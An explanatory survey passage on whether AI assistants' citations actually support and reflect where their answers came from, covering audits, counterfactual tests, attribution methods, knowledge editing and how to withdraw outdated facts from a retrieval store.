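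Companies have since added research agents, which run many searches and write reports of several pages. Published figures on how well sources support these reports differ widely. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found unsupported rates from 53.6% for Gemini's research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites much better results from DRBench, a set of 100 doctoral-level research tasks, where citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. DRBench checks whether a cited page supports the claim attached to it, so claims without a source don't lower the score, whereas *DeepTRACE* counts them as unsupported statements.

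A research agent can also lose a citation internally, because one model often gathers notes and another writes the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) sorts citation errors by where they arise: the notes may not support the final sentence, they may support it but lack citations, or they may have citations that the writing model drops, entirely or in part. When only the citation is missing, the system had support for the claim, but the reader can't find it.

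The broadest recent evidence on chat assistants comes from Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*. They collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and sent 1,000 prompts to models from the four companies that make these assistants. They split the answers into individual claims and looked for support, first in the citation right after the claim, then in the answer's other citations, and finally in search results that the assistant had retrieved but not cited. The adjacent citation supported roughly 30% to 46% of claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in uncited results. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any of these sources. These unsupported claims were the least accurate, averaging 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47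 for ChatGPT's claims that the adjacent citation supported.

Language models made these judgements, and on a sample they agreed with people 93% of the time. Amani and colleagues had a model from each company judge that company's assistant, to limit the sharing of private conversations. Some of the difference between assistants may therefore come from differences between the judges.

Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, often made statements about health that their cited pages did not appear to support. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026 and divided the overviews into 24,060 statements. They could check 12,175 of these against a cited page, and HallOumi, an open entailment classifier, classified 47.1% of those as supported. In one failure, a parent asked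 whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the overview said to keep the child awake, an instruction that none of the cited pages contained.

HallOumi was stricter than people, and Agnoli and colleagues corrected for this. They checked 100 statements by hand and judged 67 supported and 33 unsupported. From their counts of disagreements, HallOumi had accepted 51 of the 67 and 3 of the 33. If p is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should accept

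(51/67) × p + (3/33) × (1 − p)

of all statements. Setting this equal to 0.471 gives p = 0.567, which is their corrected figure of 56.7%. With only 100 hand-checked statements behind the correction, the 95% confidence interval runs from 45.3% to 68.6%.

That rate still excludes 4,996 factual statements that Google left uncited. Counting these as failures, as ALCE's recall would, lowers the corrected share to about 40%. Overviews without any citations were also most common for high-risk questions, where a wrong answer could do the most harm (17.6%, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions).

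Agnoli and colleagues cite two other audits of the same product that found more support. A non-academic evaluation by Oumi, which used the same classifier, found 67% support. An academic study, which used simpler questions and a language model as judge, found that only 11% of claims lacked support. The results evidently depend heavily on the questions and the judge, so comparing the 51.5% from 2023 with the 2026 figures can't show whether citations have improved.

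### Support without use

Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found no relation between an overview's share of supported statements and its score for accuracy and completeness. Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the points, and those with citations earned 39.2%. One possible explanation they give is that Google's model answers largely from its weights and finds matching pages afterwards. Their data can't settle this, because an entailment test compares two finished texts and doesn't show how the model produced its answer.

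The same limit applies to the uncited search results. Amani and colleagues describe claims as relying on those pages, but measured only whether the pages support the claims. ChatGPT retrieved about 43 pages per question, so one of them may well contain a fact that the model could have stated without searching.

In May 2026 the shop's assistant could have answered "30 days" from its weights and then linked to the help page because the page agreed. Recall and precision would both have been perfect, even though the assistant hadn't used the page to produce the answer. Researchers call this kind of citation post-rationalisation. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) found that entailment checks were no better than chance at telling whether a claim came from a model's weights or from the retrieved passages.

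## Whether the answer came from the source it cites

A post-rationalised citation causes no visible error until the cited page changes. Once the shop's help page gives the new period, an assistant that uses the page will answer "60 days", but one that relies on its weights may keep answering "30 days" and still link to the page. To find out which is happening, researchers edit, add or remove passages and compare the answers.

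### Correct and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful if the model had the passage in its context, the passage supports the statement, and the passage affected the statement.

They illustrate the difference with a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. One passage in its context names Berlin as the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model took the answer from the passage about the capital, citing that passage is faithful. If the model already had the answer in its weights and picked the passage because it matched, the citation is correct but post-rationalised. Readers see the same text in both cases. Citing the nightlife passage because it contains the word "Berlin" would be both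 post-rationalised and wrong.

A passage can also influence an answer without supporting it. Suppose the assistant misreads "Delivery takes three to five days" and tells a customer that refunds take five days. An entailment check would find no source for this claim, but a measure of influence would point to the delivery entry. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to generate it.

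Causal influence is hard to test when two sources agree. If the cited page and the model's weights both give 30 days, removing either leaves the answer unchanged, so neither was necessary. Wallat and colleagues therefore propose checking consequences that a faithful citation should have. Altering the relevant fact in the cited passage should change the statement, or at least how the model arrives at it. Adding irrelevant text should not change the citation if the answer stays the same.

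### Planting the answer's own words

Wallat and colleagues tested whether irrelevant text moves citations in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer with citations. The model answered Google users' questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a passage, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and ran the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if that passage came from a random document, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

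These figures don't show how often the model would have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan added the missing control in a test of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters:

1. The model answers from five passages and ends each sentence with exactly one citation.
2. Software copies four consecutive words from a sentence to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for it.
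3. The model answers again, and software checks whether the matching sentence now cites the altered passage.
4. For the control, the model answers with the same passages but without the four added words.

In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the software added four words of that sentence to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still in the context.

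On Natural Questions, the set of Google users' questions, 52 of 371 citations (14.0%) moved to the altered passage, compared with 0 of 371 in the control. No citation could move in the control because, without the four words, the context is identical to the original and the software always picks the most probable next token, so the model repeats its first answer. On three other question sets, 14.8%, 9.1% and 2.9% of citations moved. The 2.9% came from web pages instead of Wikipedia, so the rate depends on the material as well as the model.

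The control matters most for passages that the model already cites for another sentence. The researchers selected 69 such passages, so the model cited all of them somewhere in its answer without planting. After planting it cited 58, or 84%, but this figure doesn't measure whether planting worked. When the researchers counted only citations on the matching sentence, the model cited 9 of the 69 after planting and, again, none in the control. Wallat and colleagues' 55% comes from the same kind of passage and has no control.

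Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them mainly for correct final answers. On Natural Questions, the planted words moved 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of the agents' citations, about the same as the original model's 14.0%. Across all four question sets, the only statistically significant difference was an increase of 3 percentage points for one agent. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so a smaller improvement is possible. The agents had learned to run their own searches, which the test did not allow.

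Khan and Bhuyan's experiment shows that planting four copied words in a passage can move about one citation in seven on the Wikipedia-based questions. They conclude that this share of citations is unfaithful, which is more than the experiment establishes, since the original citation of the Ledger article may well have been faithful. They also concede that the altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

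### Inside one model's decision to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of a model that produce the citation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, each question twice. One run included a document with the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the other a sentence of the same form about something else. Just after the answer, the model either opens a bracket for a citation or ends the sentence with a full stop.

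They then used activation patching, which copies the model's internal numbers (activations) at one location from one run into the other. The effect is

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

where each term is the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop. If this preference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after patching, the score is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5. The patch has restored half of the difference.

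The question's wording is identical in both runs, but the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question differed, and patching them could restore or remove the citation. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model marks the name as having already appeared in the document. Many components in the middle layers then contribute to the decision to cite. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring a single component typically recovered only 10% to 30%.

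The activations at the answer were not among the most decisive. If the model cited a document because the answer came from that document, we might expect these activations to matter a lot. Van Dort and Heuss suggest instead that a separate process, which runs alongside answering and relies heavily on matching names, determines whether the model cites. This would help explain why a few copied words can lead the model to cite a document.

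The evidence for separate processes is indirect, because the study didn't map the components that produce the answer. The relevant and irrelevant documents also differed in both the name and the answer. A document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital would better test whether matching names is enough.

They did show that the components they identified control citation. Strengthening these components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations on the simple questions, with almost no effect on the answers. On 6,808 harder questions that need several documents, a 30% increase raised the number answered correctly with exactly the right citations from 4 to 124, which is still less than 2% of the questions.

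### Changing the fact and asking again

Abbas and colleagues test the answer instead of the citation marker, with a method they call counterfactual value substitution. For the shop, it would work like this:

1. The assistant answers "60 days", and the retrieved entries also contain "60 days".
2. Software changes 60 to 45 in every retrieved entry, including the titles.
3. The assistant answers the same question again.
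4. If it now answers "45 days", the test classifies the claim as contextual, meaning that it came from the entries. If it still answers "60 days", the claim came from parametric memory. If it gives neither figure, the test discards the case.

They ran the test on five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model, with 800 questions per model. The number in each model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters.

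| Model | Claims classified | From parametric memory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 6 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 38 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 35 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 56 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 70 | 15.7% |

Most answers followed the edited passages, even when the result was absurd. Qwen2.5-7B dated the first iPhone to 1967 because the passages did. But it also dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1037 while citing two passages that gave 1866. Among the four larger models, between 89% and 100% of claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages, so a reader can't identify an answer from memory by a missing citation.

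The share depends on how far the new value is from the old one. Most of the edited values were years.

| Change in the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

It is reasonable for a model to ignore a passage that dates a recent event to the wrong century. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they are partly measuring resistance to implausible evidence, and they consider the smallest change the closest to a test of provenance. The share also depends on the prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 5.4% with no worked examples to 12.6% with four.

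An early version of the test had a serious flaw, because it edited the text of each passage but not the title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its text. A model that answered "2016" might have read the title, but the test counted the answer as coming from memory. Abbas and colleagues found the flaw when human annotators disagreed with 18 of 97 automatic labels, 15 of them for this reason. They then edited the titles as well and excluded questions that themselves contained the value. The share of answers counted as coming from memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

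Qwen2.5-14B gave a more useful response in 140 cases, about a quarter of its total. It reported the edited value, gave the value it had learned in training and objected that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these as answers from the passages. Excluding them would raise the share of the model's answers that came from memory to 20.0%.

The test also can't show what produced the original answer when the entries and the weights agreed. Qwen2.5-7B could supply the value for 220 of the claims without any passages, yet it followed the edited passages on 191 of them. Its original answers may have come from its weights, the passages or both. The test does show which source the model follows when the two conflict, which is what the shop needs to know before it changes a rule.

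### Why checking support doesn't help

Abbas and colleagues next asked whether software could identify which claims came from the model's memory, without editing the passages and asking the question again. They measured each method by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

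Entailment models averaged 0.51 across the six language models, and three other entailment models did little better. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the cited passage supports the claim.

That explanation doesn't fit their own test, because the entailment models read the edited passages. In all 35 of Qwen2.5-7B's claims from memory, the cited passage no longer contained the claimed value. A good entailment model should have detected the contradiction, but these claims received a higher average support score than claims from the passages (0.329 against 0.214). The test therefore shows that entailment models can miss a changed number.

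Their explanation does apply to ordinary use, where nobody has edited the passages and even a perfect entailment model would label the answer as supported by the cited page.

### Removing passages

A more direct way to measure influence is to remove a passage and see how much less probable the answer becomes. This is called leave-one-out. For an answer R to a question Q, given a context C, the score of passage s is

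score(s) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without s, Q)

The method works poorly when two entries contain the same fact. Suppose the 60-day rule is on the shop's help page and in a product manual, and the model gives "60 days" these probabilities:

| Entries in the context | Probability of "60 days" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Help page and manual | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Help page only | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Manual only | 0.90 | 2.20 |
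| Neither | 0.10 | −2.20 |

Removing the help page alone lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.90, for a score of log(0.95/0.90) = 0.05. The manual gets the same score. Leave-one-out therefore suggests that neither entry matters much, although removing both lowers the probability to 0.10.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues address this in ContextCite by removing random combinations of passages or sentences. Their method has four steps:

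1. Choose a random subset of the context and remove the rest.
2. Compute the probability of the original answer and convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit.
3. Repeat this for many subsets.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which parts were present. The weight of each part is its score.

With only two entries, we can use all four combinations. Adding the help page raises the log-odds by 0.75 when the manual is present and by 4.39 when it is absent. An ordinary linear fit gives the help page the average of these, 2.57, as its weight. The manual's weight is also 2.57, so both entries now get credit. ContextCite also pushes small weights towards zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few parts of the context.

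This makes ContextCite practical for long contexts. In one example, it used 32 random subsets to score 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would need a separate run for each sentence. With 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out and the other simple methods on three sets of tasks. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out, partly by running the removals on a smaller model, though the resulting scores match the larger model's less closely.

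Influence scores can also help check an answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the most influential sentences and asked whether its earlier answer was correct. The model distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones much better than when it had the whole context.

*SelfCite* (2025) trains a model to cite by testing what happens when sentences are removed. It rewards a citation if the answer becomes less probable without the cited sentences (necessity) and stays probable with only those sentences (sufficiency). In the shop's example, citing only the help page scores well on sufficiency but poorly on necessity, because the model can still get the answer from the manual. Citing both entries scores well on sufficiency and also on necessity, since removing both lowers the answer's log-probability by log(0.95/0.10) = 2.25.

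In Abbas and colleagues' tests, methods that remove parts of the context did poorly at detecting claims that came from the model's memory. Leave-one-out averaged 0.61, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model it was tested on. The researchers suggest that removing a passage takes away support without offering a competing value, so the model can still give the same answer from another passage or its weights. They did not design their comparisons to show that ContextCite fails at its own task of measuring how much each part of the context contributes.

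### Influence from sources that the answer does not cite

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) compares the documents an answer cites with the documents that influenced it. It removes each retrieved document in turn, has the model answer again, and measures how much the answer's wording and citations change. A cited document counts as "used" if it had enough influence and as a "hallucinated citation" if it didn't. An uncited document with enough influence counts as "uncited influential".

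In Faizan and Alharthi's main example, a model had to say whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited the two expected documents. The software then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn, and classified one cited document as used, the other as a hallucinated citation, and seven uncited documents as influential. They call this mismatch the citation-influence gap.

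The example is weak evidence for such a gap. The average influence was 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, so each of the ten documents must have scored at least about 0.65. Even the document whose citation was supposedly hallucinated had a large effect. It fell below the threshold because the software normally sets the threshold at the median score for each question. The system also allowed only two citations per answer, so at least eight documents had to go uncited.

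Faizan and Alharthi turned off the influence test in their full run of 7,405 questions to save computation, so that run gives no estimate of how often the documents a model cites differ from those that influenced its answer. The model, which had only 3 billion parameters, cited the expected documents more reliably than it answered correctly (71.6% against 53.5%).

### Asking the model which sentences it used

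The simplest approach is to ask a model which sentences contributed to its answer. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* tests this with three commercial models on five sets of 500 questions about documents. The test gives the model only the sentences it listed and counts the list as verifiable if the model gives the same answer. On average, 65% of GPT-4o mini's lists were verifiable, compared with 74% of GPT-4o's and 53% of Gemini 2 Flash's. The unverifiable share therefore averaged between 26% and 47%, depending on the model, which is somewhat below the paper's summary of roughly half.

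The BLIP system searches for a small set of sentences that reproduces the answer. Removing one sentence at a time until no more can be removed without changing the answer took over two hours per document on one dataset and cost more than 100 times as much as asking the original question. BLIP first cuts the text down quickly, then checks the remaining sentences. This costs about as much as asking the original question.

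Even a verified set of sentences may not be the source of the answer. If the model can answer "30 days" from its weights, it will give that answer with almost any selection from the shop's documents. The test is more informative for facts the model could not have learned in training, such as the contents of a private contract.

### Comparing answers with and without the context

If a model already gives an answer a high probability without the context, it is more likely to have answered from memory. For a value v, the comparison is

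contrast(v) = log p(v | C, Q) − log p(v | Q)

Suppose the model gives "60" a probability of 0.95 with the shop's entries and 0.10 without them. The contrast is log(0.95/0.10) = 2.25, so the entries made a large difference. If it gives "30" a probability of 0.95 with the entries and 0.60 without them, the contrast is only 0.46, and there is more reason to doubt that the answer came from the entries.

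This was the most successful kind of signal that Abbas and colleagues tested. These are its average AUROC scores across the six models, alongside those of other methods:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Contrast at the value itself | 0.79 |
| Contrast over the whole sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.61 |
| Entailment | 0.51 |

The change in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's next-token prediction is, scored highest. Averaging over a sentence weakens the signal because most of its words don't depend on the disputed fact. The model's confidence with the context present didn't help, because the passages make it confident in either case.

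The 0.79 score is also inflated, because the software was given the number to examine. When it had to check every number in an answer from Qwen2.5-7B, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

A high score mainly reflects what the model has learned, which is only loosely related to what it used to answer. In the substitution test, only 13.2% of the 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without the passages came from memory, compared with 2.9% of the claims it could not. The method does worst on those 220 claims, with an AUROC of 0.65, yet their origin matters most because the model could have supplied them from memory or from the passages.

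### Why most flags would be wrong

A detector with a fairly good score can still produce mostly false alarms if claims from memory are rare. Suppose 8% of the assistant's claims come from memory, and a detector flags 70% of these along with 20% of the claims that really came from the entries. Out of 1,000 claims:

- 80 come from memory, and the detector flags 56 of them.
- 920 come from the entries, and the detector flags 184 of them.

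Only 56 of the 240 flags (23%) are correct. For half of its flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about 6% of the claims that came from the entries.

Whether 23% is good enough depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Abbas and colleagues show that if missing a claim from memory is c times as harmful as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile only when the share of correct flags exceeds 1/(1 + c). At 23%, a miss must be at least 3.3 times as harmful. That may hold if a false alarm only sends an employee to check a sound citation and a miss leads to a wrongly refused refund. In their own tests, the share of correct flags never exceeded 45%, so no detector was worth using when both errors were equally harmful. When misses were five times as harmful as false alarms, the best case reduced total harm by 46%, but it required flagging 35% of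 all claims.

### Larger and newer models

Most of these experiments used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The exceptions are Command R+ in the planting test, which had no control, and the GPT-4o and Gemini models that had to list their own sources. All of these models are well behind those that companies sell in late 2026. *SelfCite* also includes scores for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, but those scores combine citation recall and precision and don't measure whether the model used the passage.

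The smaller models don't give a clear basis for predicting what larger ones do. Within the Qwen family, the share of claims from memory rose with size, from 1.2% to 13.3%. But Llama had a higher share than a Qwen model almost twice its size, so training matters too. Larger models may also be more likely to point out a conflict, as Qwen2.5-14B did, which would warn the reader even when the answer follows the wrong source.

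The contrast method requires each token's probability with and without the context, and Abbas and colleagues note that companies don't expose these probabilities for their leading models. Value substitution requires only the answers, so the shop could run it on a rented model. An employee would copy the knowledge base, change 60 to 55 in every entry and title, and ask the refund question again. If the assistant still answered "60 days", the figure came either from the model's weights or from a copy the employee had missed, and the shop would know that editing the help page was not enough.

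## Replacing and deleting facts without retraining

Lewis and colleagues ran an early test of whether changing the store changes the answers. They built two indexes from copies of Wikipedia, one from December 2016 and one from December 2018, and listed 82 world leaders who had changed between those dates. They asked the same model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index.

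| Index | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The weights were identical in both runs, so the difference came from the index. The 12% may partly reflect newer articles that still mention former leaders.

The test replaced the whole collection at once, which is easier than what the shop has to do. When the refund period goes from 30 to 60 days, the shop changes one rule and keeps the rest of the collection, which may still contain copies of the old rule in places nobody thinks to check.

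### Editing the weights instead

Developers can also try to change a single fact inside the model. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson). An edit replaces the object, here with Rishi Sunak. The ROME method changes a layer of the network where the model appears to store the fact, so that the model completes "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is" with the new name. MEMIT extends ROME to large sets of facts by changing several layers.

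ROME stands for Rank-One Model Editing, and a simplified version of the arithmetic shows why such edits have side effects. A layer multiplies an incoming list of numbers by a table of weights, W. Let k be the list that represents the United Kingdom, and v the output that would make the model name Sunak. The edit is

W_new = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

where (v − Wk)kᵀ is a table of products, each pairing one number from v − Wk with one from k. The new table turns k into v, as intended. But another subject, represented by the list j, also has its output shifted, by (k · j)/(k · k) times the same amount. If k is (1, 0) and j is (0.6, 0.8), that subject gets 60% of a change that nobody meant it to have. The real method adjusts for the lists that the layer usually receives, which reduces this spillover but doesn't eliminate it.

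| | Editing an entry | Editing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A text and its embedding | Numbers in one or more layers |
| Access needed | The store | The model's weights |
| Main cost | Embedding and indexing the new text, then a search for every question | Computing the edit, with no extra cost per question |
| Undoing it | Restore the old entry | Restore saved weights, which also loses later edits |
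| Side effects | Only on answers for which the retriever returns the entry | Possible on any answer |

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) points out that an update stored outside the weights is unavailable when retrieval fails or the system doesn't search at all. The assistant may then answer with the 30 days stored in its weights. On the other hand, a retrieved entry that confuses the model affects only that answer and leaves the model unchanged.

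### Half a million updates

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, compared the two approaches on a large scale. Their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, comes from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Software compared successive copies from February to July 2024 to find new and changed facts, and a language model turned these into questions. This produced 506,035 question-and-answer pairs in eight batches.

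After each batch, the researchers tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked the original questions, reworded versions, and versions in the style of a character such as a pirate or a detective. They also asked about similar facts that should have stayed the same and asked questions that combined two updated facts.

ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred updates. WISE, which was designed for long series of edits, lasted longer, but its accuracy fell back to the unedited model's within about 10,000 updates. Ordinary further training did better than all three. The researchers trained a small set of additional weights on each batch. After about 100,000 updates, blending each new set with the previous ones helped.

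Retrieval did best by a wide margin. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on the original questions, 78.6% on the reworded ones and 66.2% on those in character, and answering took at most twice as long. But the near-perfect score means little, because the store contained the test questions and their answers. The lower scores better indicate how retrieval would perform with customers, who rarely use a help page's exact words. Accuracy on earlier batches also declined as the store grew and more entries competed for the two places in the context.

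WikiBigEdit mainly tests adding facts. For example, one of its questions is which continent Krasnodar is in, and the answer did not change in 2024. The experiment added entries to the store but did not test removing them, so it doesn't show how well retrieval works when the store contains both an old rule and a new one.

### Facts that follow from a changed fact

When a footballer changes clubs, facts such as the player's home stadium should change too, but the player's nationality should not. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses the term "positive ripple effects" for the changes that should follow an edit and "negative ripple effects" for unintended changes to other facts.

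Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE to test the changes that ought to follow. After an edit makes Rishi Sunak prime minister, for example, they ask who is married to the British prime minister. The questions chain two to four facts, and most of the edits are invented, so that the model can't already know the answer. These are the results for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters:

| | Edited facts recalled | Chained questions correct | Correct when the model writes out its steps |
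|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The edited model can usually repeat the new fact but rarely uses it to infer others. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these methods hard-code an answer instead of integrating the fact with the rest of the model's knowledge.

They propose keeping the edits in a store and searching it at every step. Their method, MeLLo, works like this:

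1. The model breaks the question into parts, starting with "Who is the British prime minister?"
2. It answers the first part from its weights: Boris Johnson.
3. The retriever finds the closest edited fact, which names Rishi Sunak.
4. The model checks whether the two conflict. If they do, it uses the edited fact.
5. It uses that answer to form the next part, "Who is married to Rishi Sunak?", and repeats the process.

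GPT-J answered 38.9% of the chained questions this way when the store held one case's edits, but only 14.2% when it held the edits from 3,000 cases. MEMIT did worse with 3,000 cases, at 5.4%. A stronger model helps considerably. GPT-3.5 scored 30.9% with all 3,000 cases, and 85.5% on a separate set of 1,868 real changes, such as new heads of state.

*DeepEdit* (2024) reports that 998 of the benchmark's 3,000 expected answers became wrong when all the edits were in the store together, because an edit for one question changed a fact that another question relied on. Zhong and colleagues corrected the benchmark in September 2024, and the figures here come from the corrected version.

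In WikiBigEdit, retrieval barely improved answers to questions that require linking two facts. Thede and colleagues searched once, using the whole question, which didn't state the intermediate fact. The search found both facts only 10% of the time. Even when it found both, the models did little better than with one, so searching in steps would solve only part of the problem for models of that size.

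Newer methods for changing the model itself have made progress on multi-step questions, so the poor results for ROME and MEMIT don't show that weight editing must fail on them. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) repeats a ROME edit in several layers, which adds 15.5 percentage points on two-step questions but does some damage to unrelated facts and to how natural the text sounds. *EngramEdit* (2026) puts the new facts in a memory inside the model that particular word sequences activate. When the model writes out its steps, this method is nearly three times as accurate on MQuAKE as the best competing method. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports only about 30% accuracy on two-step questions after ordinary further training, but its own method raises accuracy above what the unedited model achieved with the original facts.

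A knowledge base can also contain consequences derived from a fact. Suppose one of the shop's help pages says "A parcel delivered on 1 June can be returned until 1 July". A search for "30 days" won't find this sentence, but it becomes wrong when the refund period changes. If the assistant instead calculates the date from the current rule each time, there is no stored date to correct.

### Every copy of the refund rule

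Software may have derived several other copies of the old rule from the help page, and none of them changes when an employee edits the page.

| Derived copy | State after the edit | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | Two overlapping entries still give 30 days | Split the new page and retire both old entries |
| Embeddings | Each old entry keeps its embedding | Embed the new passages |
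| Search index | Searches still lead to the old entries | Add the new entries and hide the old ones |
| Graph links | A stored link still connects "refund period" with "30 days" | Remove links that have no other support |
| Summaries | "Our policies in brief" still gives 30 days | Write them again from current entries |
| Cached answers | A saved reply still says "30 days" | Discard them |

Graph links and cached answers can remain after the entry they came from is deleted. Some systems extract facts from documents and store them as graph links, which are connections between names. A cached answer is a finished reply that the software saves so it can answer a common question without using the retriever or calling the model again.

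The shop also has to correct or withdraw the old manual. The manual isn't a copy of the help page, and its passages have their own source identifier, so searching the records for everything derived from the page won't find them.

To save effort, some software edits a stored passage, for example changing "30" to "60", but keeps the old embedding. This works only if the passage's topic stays the same, and any check that the embedding matches the text will fail.

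### How a withdrawn rule can still reach a customer

Even if the shop remembers every copy, it can handle them in the wrong order. Suppose this happens on 4 June 2026:

- At 14:20, Ortiz saves the new help page, and the software clears all cached answers.
- At 14:22, a customer asks about refunds. The index still contains only the old rule, so the assistant answers "30 days", and the software saves that answer for a day.
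- At 14:25, the new entry enters the index and the software hides the old ones.
- At 15:00, another customer asks the same question and gets the saved "30 days", with a link to a page that now says 60.

An employee who searches the store at 15:00 will find only the correct rule. The mistake was to clear the cache while the assistant could still produce the old answer.

The same thing can happen in other ways. A nightly import may read an outdated export of the website and add the old page again. A second server may not have received the deletion. If the shop restores last week's backup after a fault, it also restores the old entry.

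Once the shop knows which entries are wrong, this order avoids these problems:

1. Correct the source, and pause any import that could bring the old text back.
2. Use the provenance records to list everything the software derived from the old entries.
3. Split, embed and index the new text, but keep it hidden from searches for now.
4. Show the new entries and hide the old ones in a single operation on every server. From this moment, reject any summary, link or cached answer whose record lists a hidden entry.
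5. Rebuild the summaries and links from the current entries.
6. Clear the cached answers. The assistant may still be finishing a reply that it began before the switch, so the software should save a reply only if all the entries behind it are still current.
7. Ask the assistant the question in several wordings, then resume the imports.
8. Keep a list of withdrawn entries, and apply it again after restoring any backup.

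The fourth step requires a record of which entries each summary came from. Without it, the software can't identify the outdated summaries, and the shop has to discard every summary that might contain the rule.

When the shop withdraws something without replacing it, such as a dangerous instruction in a manual, it should hide the entry before doing the rest, because briefly giving no answer is better than giving harmful answers for another hour.

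### Why vector databases hide entries instead of removing them

Hiding an entry is usually all that a vector database does when someone deletes it, because of how its index works. Many of these databases use a hierarchical navigable small world graph, or HNSW. Each embedding is a point with links to some of its nearest neighbours. The bottom layer contains every point, and the layers above contain fewer and fewer, so their links cover longer distances. A search goes as follows:

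1. It starts from a fixed point in the top layer.
2. It moves to whichever linked neighbour is closest to the question, and repeats this until no neighbour is closer.
3. It drops to the next layer and continues from the same point.
4. In the bottom layer, it collects the closest points it can find.

The time this takes grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so doubling the collection adds only a roughly constant amount.

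The links make deletion awkward. Suppose the packaging rule links to the 30-day entry, which is on the only path to the new 60-day entry. If the database deletes the 30-day entry, a search that reaches the packaging rule can't find the 60-day entry, even though it is in the store. To prevent this, the database would have to find every entry that linked to the deleted one and connect it to new neighbours.

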